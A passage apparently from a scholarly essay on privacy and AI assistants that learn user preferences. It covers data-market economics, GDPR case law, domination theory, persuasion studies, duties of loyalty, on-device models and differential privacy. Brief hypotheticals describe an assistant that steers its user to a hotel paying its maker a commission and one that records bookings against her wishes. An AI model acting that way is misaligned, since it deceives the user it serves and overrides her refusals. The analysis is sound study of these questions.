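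In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues worked out how such connections affect the price of data. Suppose a company wants to estimate a numerical trait of Harriet's that is strongly correlated with her sister's. If the correlation is ρ and both values follow a bell curve, learning the sister's value exactly removes a fraction ρ² of the uncertainty about Harriet's. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

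Suppose that each sister would lose $100 if the company learned her trait completely, and proportionally less if it learned only part. Neither would sell her data for less than $100 if the other weren't selling. But if Harriet expects her sister to sell, she will lose $81 whatever she does. Selling her own data would add only $19 to that loss, so she accepts an offer of $20. Her sister reasons the same way. The company pays $40 in total, and the sisters lose $200 in privacy.

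Both sisters sold, and each ended up $80 worse off than if neither had. An economist who looked only at the price would conclude that each valued her privacy at no more than $20, which is another reason market prices can understate a privacy preference. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this effect leads people to share too much data. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if nobody could buy or sell the data.

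If one person's refusal protects so little, a stronger right for each individual won't solve the whole problem. Giving every affected person a veto would solve it but would be too restrictive, since Harriet would need her husband's permission to tell her assistant that he likes the window seat. A more workable rule would let the assistant use what it learns about him to help Harriet book for the two of them, but not build a profile of him or pass the information to anyone else. Contextual integrity supports this rule, since people have long told secretaries and travel agents about their families on similar terms. The rule protects him only if it binds the assistant's maker as well as Harriet.

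### What European data protection law would forbid

According to *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, the Federal Trade Commission in the United States mostly enforces the promises companies make in their own privacy notices. A company that learns people's preferences from their behavior can therefore do a great deal, provided its notice is frank enough. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also limits what companies may do even when they have disclosed it.

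Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. If Harriet's assistant recorded her bookings to choose seats, its maker couldn't simply reuse them to assess her health for an insurer. The principle limits data use only if the stated purpose is narrow. European regulators advised in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague, and "learning what the user wants" seems no better. Under Russell's third principle, all human behavior is evidence about preferences, so a purpose that broad would permit recording everything the user does.

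Data minimization requires a company to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. For choosing between an aisle and a window seat, one question was as good as nine recorded bookings, so a company could hardly argue that it needs years of bookings. The requirement is less clear for an assistant meant to notice needs its user never mentions, because nobody can say beforehand which recordings will matter. A regulator would have to decide whether such an open-ended purpose is specific enough.

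In October 2024, the EU Court of Justice applied data minimization to a large collection of behavioral data in *Schrems v Meta* (case C-446/21). Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had been receiving advertisements aimed at gay people. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion but not on his Facebook profile. The Court held that a social network may not combine and analyze all the personal data it obtains, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data.

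The Court also held that Schrems's public statement didn't entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation to target advertisements at him. This is close to Rumbold and Wilson's position, because disclosing a fact in one place doesn't waive protection for everything else that bears on it. The ruling concerns advertising, and an assistant that works for its user might be justified in processing more data. But the Court's reasoning would count heavily against a learner that kept data on every kind of behavior forever because any of it might prove informative.

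The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals facts such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific ground to process it. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly, as a partner's name may reveal someone's sexual orientation. The stricter rules therefore apply to an assistant that deliberately infers a user's religion from their meals, even if it collected only restaurant bills.

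Bystanders have these protections too, except that the GDPR doesn't apply to what a private person does purely for personal or household purposes, so Harriet can keep notes about her husband. In *Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014), the Court held that a home security camera that also films the street falls outside this exception. Glasses that record strangers in public raise the same issue. The exception also doesn't cover a company that processes the recordings for its own purposes.

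In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As first published, the proposal would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to process personal data for developing and operating AI systems, if they meet certain safeguards and let people object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in an AI system despite the company's efforts to avoid it. It would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person. Such a proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, which may differ from the original.

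A company that builds a preference learner would gain most from the proposal's provision on legitimate interest. The company might no longer have to ask Harriet before training on her data, and she would have to object if she didn't want it used. The experiments on defaults suggest that far fewer people would then keep their data out. Purpose limitation and data minimization would still apply. The proposal would do little for a company that wanted to treat its own users' data as anonymous, since the company knows who they are.

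Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that existing law protects people better against collection than against inference. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they propose a right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation and are hard to verify, but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

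This right would not restrict guesses about Harriet's seat preference, because little depends on it. It would stop a lender from using her assistant's guess that she is depressed unless the lender could justify the guess. A method that was wrong about five out of every six people it flagged would fail on reliability alone. But if her sleep and messages predicted depression well, and depression predicted missed payments, the lender could show both relevance and reliability. Harriet's protection would then depend on whether a regulator or court accepted that a lender should not use her sleep and messages, however much they reveal.

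## Who controls the model of a person, and what technical protection can do

A lender can use an assistant's guess about Harriet only if it can get the guess from whoever holds her user model. The holder is usually the assistant's maker, but it could be her employer, the police, or a company that buys the maker, and the model predicts her equally well for all of them.

### One estimate, many uses

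An assistant that works for Harriet picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(θ) × U(a, θ)

where P(θ) is its estimate of what she wants and U(a, θ) is what the action is worth to her. Someone with a different aim can keep the estimate and change the rest:

Σ P(θ) × Σ P(choice | a, θ) × V(choice)

Now a is a price, an offer or a message, P(choice | a, θ) is the probability of her response, and V(choice) is what that response is worth to the holder. To learn θ, the assistant already needed a theory of how she chooses, so the new holder has little to add except V.

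Suppose an aisle seat is worth between $0 and $100 more than a window seat to each traveler, with every value equally likely, and the airline has plenty of aisle seats. If the airline knows only this distribution, it earns the most by charging $50 extra for an aisle seat. Half the travelers pay, so the airline earns an average of $25 extra per traveler, and travelers gain an average of $12.50 in value beyond what they pay. If the airline has an accurate model of each traveler's preferences, it can charge each one just under what the aisle seat is worth to them. It then earns almost $50 extra per traveler, and travelers gain almost nothing.

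Everyone gets the aisle seat in the second case, and nobody pays more than she thinks it is worth. But Harriet, who values it at $80, used to gain $30 and now gains almost nothing, because the airline has an estimate that her assistant made to please her.

An employer that knew how much an employee dislikes moving house could work out the smallest raise that would keep her. A government with similar knowledge of its critics could predict which of them would stop speaking out after a tax inspection. A general assistant might learn both kinds of fact for harmless reasons.

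### Power that nobody uses

Even if an assistant's maker never sells its model of a user or uses it against her, she may have lost some freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. He calls this condition domination. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes all day, but only because his master allows it, so he has to stay in his master's favor.

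Andrew Roberts applied the idea to information in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015). People who learn a lot about someone gain power over her, so a loss of privacy can expose her to domination even if they never use what they know. This explains why it is troubling that Thomson's neighbor owns an X-ray device, even though he hasn't pointed it at your safe. He may not have violated any right to privacy, but you now depend on his restraint.

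Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view of freedom, reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master were certain never to interfere, his power would not reduce the other person's freedom. On their view, an unused user model harms Harriet only through the risk that someone will use it later.

That risk may still be large, because a user model can outlast the good intentions of the people who built it. If, for illustration, there is a 2% chance each year that a sale, a break-in or a change of government puts the model in the hands of someone who would use it against the user, the chance over twenty years is about 33%. Both views can support strict limits on who holds such models.

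The two views disagree more about remedies. If the problem is risk, a company with a spotless record is nearly good enough, but if it is domination, Harriet needs enforceable rights, such as the right to inspect the model, delete it, or sue. Pettit's view also has to explain why Harriet's sister doesn't dominate her, even though her sister knows enough to hurt her badly. A plausible answer is that Harriet knows as much about her sister, and that other people would hold her sister to account. Neither is true of a company whose workings Harriet can't see.

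### Does knowing someone make her easier to persuade?

The domination argument is stronger if a user model helps its holder steer people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* with 900 people, who debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

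The researchers compared every condition with debates between two people who had no such information. When GPT-4 had the information, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the information.

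The 81.2% figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of using GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. In the corrected estimate, the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit or no benefit from knowing six facts about someone.

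Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, which could detect a much smaller effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

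The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and her explanation of it into the model's instructions, or trained the model on conversations labeled with these and nine demographic and political facts. They also trained a second model on the same information to choose which of several possible replies was most likely to persuade that person. Overall, personalization added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

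By comparison, telling a model to be persuasive moved people by 8.34 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence added another 2.29. Personal data therefore had about a twentieth of the effect of the instruction to be persuasive. This is the best estimate available for a single political conversation, and Salvi and colleagues' corrected result is too imprecise to contradict it.

Other results are mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from demographic tailoring, but they point out in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they tested one model and one way of instructing it, so their result may be a lower bound on the benefit. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong traits did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a fundraiser with an inaccurate user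 model might do better to send generic appeals.

Machines can also be very persuasive without relying on such knowledge. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI systems against elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

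The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

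On this evidence, a persuader that lost its file on Harriet would still be almost as able to win an argument with her. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies that build persuasive systems may gain influence, because they can decide which positions the systems will argue for. This could happen even if every campaign had equal access to the systems.

### Steering over time and steering by selection

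A personal assistant talks to its user every day, perhaps for years, so a single debate is a poor test of it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no memory of earlier days, another had summaries of past conversations, and a third had a profile of the user based on a long survey.

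The personalized versions did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or, in a test of over-reliance, accept more of its impossible suggestions. People who had used the version with memory did accept slightly more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations. This result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. After the first session, users of both personalized versions were less inclined to take the advice than everyone else. The version with memory had no stored information yet, so its different instructions may explain some of the difference.

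Users of all three versions revealed more about themselves as the days went on, and the number of disclosures grew slightly faster with the version that had memory. If that result holds up, having a user model leads people to disclose more of the data that can improve it. But Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, and it lasted only five days, so it can't rule out a small influence that accumulates.

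These experiments also leave out an important use of a user model, which is choosing whom to approach. A real campaign makes that choice, but the researchers assigned people to conversations at random and decided what each machine would argue for. Suppose a tenth of voters are open-minded, and a message persuades one in ten of them and nobody else. Sending it to 1,000 voters at random wins over about 10 people. With accurate user models, the campaign can send it to 1,000 open-minded voters and win over about 100. A trial that only compared tailored and generic wording would not measure this tenfold gain, because the message itself is no more persuasive.

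Sellers likewise choose what to show and when. In the Alibaba experiment, clicks and sales dropped sharply when the homepage stopped using customers' personal data, although no machine-written arguments were involved. The evidence that user models help their holders select offers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models help them write better arguments. Even small effects may be worth a lot to a company with a hundred million users.

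### A duty of loyalty

One remedy leaves the user model with the company and restricts what the company may do with it. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones obvious, and puts the user's interests first.

Suppose Harriet would get $10 more value from one hotel than from another, but the second pays her assistant's maker a $15 commission. A loyal assistant would book the first, but one that weighed Harriet's and its maker's interests equally would book the second, because the $15 commission exceeds her $10 loss. She would probably never find out, since the assistant chose the hotel knowing what she would accept.

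Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure would solve this, because companies would bury the notices in their terms of use or show so many that people stopped reading them. They want the maker's income to depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. The maker could include the assistant in the price of a phone or charge a subscription, though Aguirre and colleagues worry that with a subscription, only people who can afford it might have a loyal assistant. They don't expect market pressure to be enough, because consumers have often preferred a free or faster product to a more private one.

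Loyalty would also increase the amount of data in one place, because people tell more to an assistant they trust. The extra data makes the assistant more useful to them, but it also makes the model of them more valuable to anyone who takes it over. A maker that is loyal now could later release an update that serves its own interests instead. Someone worried about domination would therefore want the law to impose a duty of loyalty.

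Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a legal duty of this kind in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must act in their clients' interest because clients depend on them and can't easily check their work. Balkin argues that online companies that collect personal data and invite people's trust are in a similar position, and so should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor owes a patient.

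Lina Khan and David Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They point out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who gain when the company extracts more from its users. A doctor doesn't normally earn more by making patients sicker, but a company funded by targeted advertising earns more by keeping people online and learning as much about them as it can. Such a company would have to give up its main business if it took a duty of loyalty seriously, and a duty weak enough for the business to survive would protect users very little while making the company look respectable. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would distract from reforms that reduce the companies' power, such as breaking them up or banning some kinds of advertising.

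Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a new legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' wishes. This answers the point about directors fairly well, but not the worry that the duty would be weak, because its strength would depend on what courts and regulators are willing to forbid. The criticism applies much less to an assistant its users pay for, which is partly why Aguirre and colleagues distinguish their proposal from Balkin's.

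A duty of loyalty would be hard to enforce because an assistant advises Harriet in a private conversation adapted to her, whereas outsiders can compare the search results two people receive. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that when a chatbot gives medical advice, its omissions and aims are harder to inspect than the order of a results page. The duty also binds only the company, not a thief, and a government can override it.

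Loyalty also doesn't settle whether the assistant may watch. An assistant devoted to Harriet's interests might record eleven of her bookings against her wishes because it expects the recording to benefit her. A duty of loyalty would prevent this only if it required the assistant to obey her refusals.

### Keeping the model on her own device

If Harriet's assistant runs on her phone and her user model never leaves it, the maker can't read the model, sell it, lose it in a data breach or quietly put it to a new use. Keeping models on phones makes the most difference to mass surveillance. One order to a company that holds its users' models can expose millions of people, often without their knowledge, whereas someone who wants models stored on phones has to get into each phone.

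Police who want one particular model can seize the phone that holds it. In the United States, they have generally needed a warrant to search an arrested person's phone since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Riley v. California*. American courts disagree about when a suspect must reveal a passcode. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted data in some circumstances, and refusing is a crime.

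The authorities may also turn to the device's maker. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after outsiders unlocked the phone. Apple had already given the FBI older backups from its servers, but it had no copy of the newer data on the phone. The government could still ask Apple for help because Apple controlled the phone's software.

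The person using a phone or laptop may not own it. If Harriet's employer owns and administers her laptop, the employer can get access to a user model stored there. Meta's tool recorded employees on their work computers, and local storage would have protected them from outsiders more than from Meta. A husband who knows the passcode to his spouse's device can also get access to a model stored on it. Coco's local observer still relies on cloud models to carry out tasks, so an assistant can also send out some of the information it holds while helping.

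Deleting old recordings from the device would help only a little, because a thief or police officer may want the assistant's conclusions more than the evidence behind them.

Local processing also doesn't determine whose interests the assistant serves. The assistant's maker could send every phone the same list of advertisements and let the software pick the one its user is least able to resist. Harriet's phone would still steer her choices, even though the company would learn nothing about her.

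### Differential privacy

A company that never sees its users' data can't easily improve its product from their experience. Scientific American's *Private Smarts* describes federated learning, an approach Google was testing, in which the company sends its current model to each phone. The phone adjusts the model using its stored data and returns the adjusted version, and the company averages the versions it receives. The raw data stays on the phones, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of it from the models.

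Differential privacy puts a limit on what such results can reveal. It is a guarantee that a system's output would be almost equally likely if one person's data were replaced. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's entry, and let M be a procedure that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

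A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 0.1, replacing Harriet's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so someone who sees the result learns very little about her in particular.

Harriet's phone can apply the guarantee before it sends anything, which is called local differential privacy. Suppose a company wants to know how many people prefer the aisle. At ε = 1, each phone reports its owner's true preference with probability 0.731 and the opposite with probability 0.269. Nobody can be confident of Harriet's preference from her report. But if the share of people who prefer the aisle is p, the expected share of "aisle" reports is 0.269 + 0.462p, so the company can estimate p. With a million phones, its estimate will typically be off by about a tenth of a percentage point.

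Apple has used local differential privacy to improve word and emoji suggestions, and Google has used it to find malware threats to its browser. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, told Scientific American that these methods reveal trends in large groups but not the facts about individuals that an assistant needs.

### Why a private assistant books the wrong seat

The definition shows how serious this problem is for an assistant. Suppose Harriet's booking itself has to be differentially private with respect to her own data, and the assistant must serve aisle lovers and window lovers equally well, so it can't book the aisle for everybody. Let p be the chance that it books the right seat.

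If Harriet prefers the aisle, the assistant books the aisle with probability p. If her data were replaced with a window lover's, it would book the aisle only by mistake, with probability 1 − p. The guarantee requires

p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p)

and therefore

p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Highest chance of the right seat | Most that one booking can multiply an observer's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.1 |
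| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 20 |
| 3.89 | 0.980 | 49 |

At ε = 0.1, the assistant is barely more accurate than a coin toss. To match the 98% accuracy it would get by asking Harriet a question, it needs an ε of about 3.89, and then anyone who sees the booking can be almost as sure of her taste as the assistant is. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because any booking that suits Harriet is evidence of her taste.

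Repeated bookings worsen the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. If the assistant draws fresh noise for each of ten flights at ε = 1, the combined guarantee weakens to ε = 10, which permits the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. To keep the total at 1, the assistant would have to use ε = 0.1 per flight, and it would pick the right seat 52.5% of the time. It could instead make one noisy guess and reuse it for every flight without any further loss of privacy, but then 27% of its users would get the wrong seat every time.

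### Protecting Harriet from everyone else

Harriet may want to hide her seat preference from other customers, including any who try to work it out from what the system recommends to them. Joint differential privacy protects her by requiring that the outputs everyone else receives hardly depend on her data. It places no such limit on her own output, so the system can still use her preference to choose her seat.

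*Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) applied the idea to a standard model of online recommendation. Users arrive one at a time, each with information such as search terms and past purchases. The system offers each user one option and observes how well it turns out. The expected result depends on features of the user and the option, weighted the same way for everybody, and the system has to learn the weights as it goes.

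Take two histories, S and S′, that are identical except for what happened with user t. The system A is jointly differentially private if, for every set E of possible sequences of recommendations to the users after t,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main guarantee fails. The recommendation to user t herself doesn't appear in the condition, so it can be as personal as she needs. Even if all later users pooled what they saw, they would learn little about her.

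Researchers judge such systems by their regret, the expected reward lost by not knowing the right weights from the start. Shariff and Sheffet prove that under ordinary differential privacy, with ε below ln 2 and δ below 0.25, regret must grow in proportion to the number of users, n, so the average loss per user never approaches zero. Likewise, the seat formula gives at most a two-thirds chance of a right booking at ε = ln 2, so among a million travelers, at least a third would get the wrong seat.

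Under joint differential privacy, the main term in their bound on regret is, leaving out logarithmic factors,

√n × d^(3/4) / √ε

where d is the number of features. Regret now grows more slowly than the number of users, so the average loss per user shrinks toward zero. Cutting ε to a quarter doubles the bound, and four times as many users bring the average back to where it was. For a company with many customers, this is a modest price.

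The method adds noise to the running totals from which the system estimates the shared weights. Harriet's data enters every total after her visit, so protecting her in each one separately would take a lot of noise. The system therefore stores noisy sums over blocks of users, arranged as a tree, and builds each total from a few of these sums. With a million users, her data enters at most 21 blocks. The system then combines the noisy weights with exact information about the current user.

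However, the guarantee covers only one booking. If Harriet makes fifty bookings at ε = 0.1 each, the protection for her whole history is closer to ε = 5, which allows a factor of about 148. A company that advertises a small ε should say whether it applies to each booking or to each person.

Harriet also has to trust whoever runs the system, because they receive her true data. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) contrasts this with local differential privacy, where users' devices add the noise so that users don't have to trust anyone, but regret is much higher. Shuffling is a compromise in which an intermediary mixes up the users' reports so that the company can't tell who sent which. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends both shuffling and joint privacy to a broader class of models, which can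 describe yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone clicks.

### Training language models on private preferences

Companies train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments can reveal a person's politics or health, especially when the question came from their own life. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Fan Wu and colleagues applied differential privacy to the whole process. They added noise when training the model on example answers, training a second model to predict people's judgments, and using the second model's scores to improve the first.

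A later method, *PROPS* (2025), by Noel Teku and colleagues, protects only the judgments and treats the questions and answers as public, so it needs less noise for the same ε. This advantage disappears if the questions are sensitive too, as many questions to a personal assistant are. *PROPS* trains in stages, and the privately trained model from one stage helps label data for the next.

The simplest way to protect a judgment is to reverse it at random, as the phones did with seats. At ε = 1, about 27% of the judgments are reversed. A company then needs at least 4.7 times as many judgments to estimate, with the same precision, what share of people prefer one answer. It can usually collect that many for a question about people in general, but not for one about Harriet, who may give ten judgments in all.

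Shenfeld and colleagues' method describes each user as a mixture of base rewards, so a personal assistant that used it could divide the learning between the company and the user's phone. The company could add noise when learning the base rewards, and Harriet's phone could work out her mixture without noise. Nobody else would need her responses, and the noise would hardly affect her. The noise would also give a privacy guarantee to the people whose data shaped the base rewards.

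### Objections that remain

Even that assistant would have to observe Harriet. If she objects to a camera in the kitchen, keeping the recordings there does little to address her objection.

It could also still infer things she never meant to reveal. Suppose a company uses differential privacy with a strict ε and learns that people who read about air accidents at night before a trip are often afraid of flying. Her phone applies the pattern to her and concludes that she is afraid. Differential privacy has worked as intended, because the company would have found the same pattern without her data. Rumbold and Wilson would still say that the conclusion may infringe her right to privacy, and she could not have prevented it by refusing to contribute her data.

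Her husband is in a similar position. Noise can keep his habits out of the shared model, but her own assistant has learned, without his consent, when he sleeps and where he likes to sit.

People also respond to what they believe about an observer, and few understand what a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 means. Alice will keep reading the blog she likes less unless she trusts the guarantee. An assistant with excellent privacy protection may therefore learn from behavior just as guarded as if its protection were poor.

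Differential privacy does resemble a constraint in that, once someone has fixed ε, the system must respect it however useful the data would be. The assistant that weighed privacy against better seats, by contrast, recorded more as the stakes rose. But ε limits only what the outputs reveal about a person, so the system can still watch her and draw conclusions. The company also usually chooses ε. If it finds that ε = 1 makes its product too inaccurate, it can raise ε to 3, and Harriet would see no difference except perhaps slightly better recommendations.
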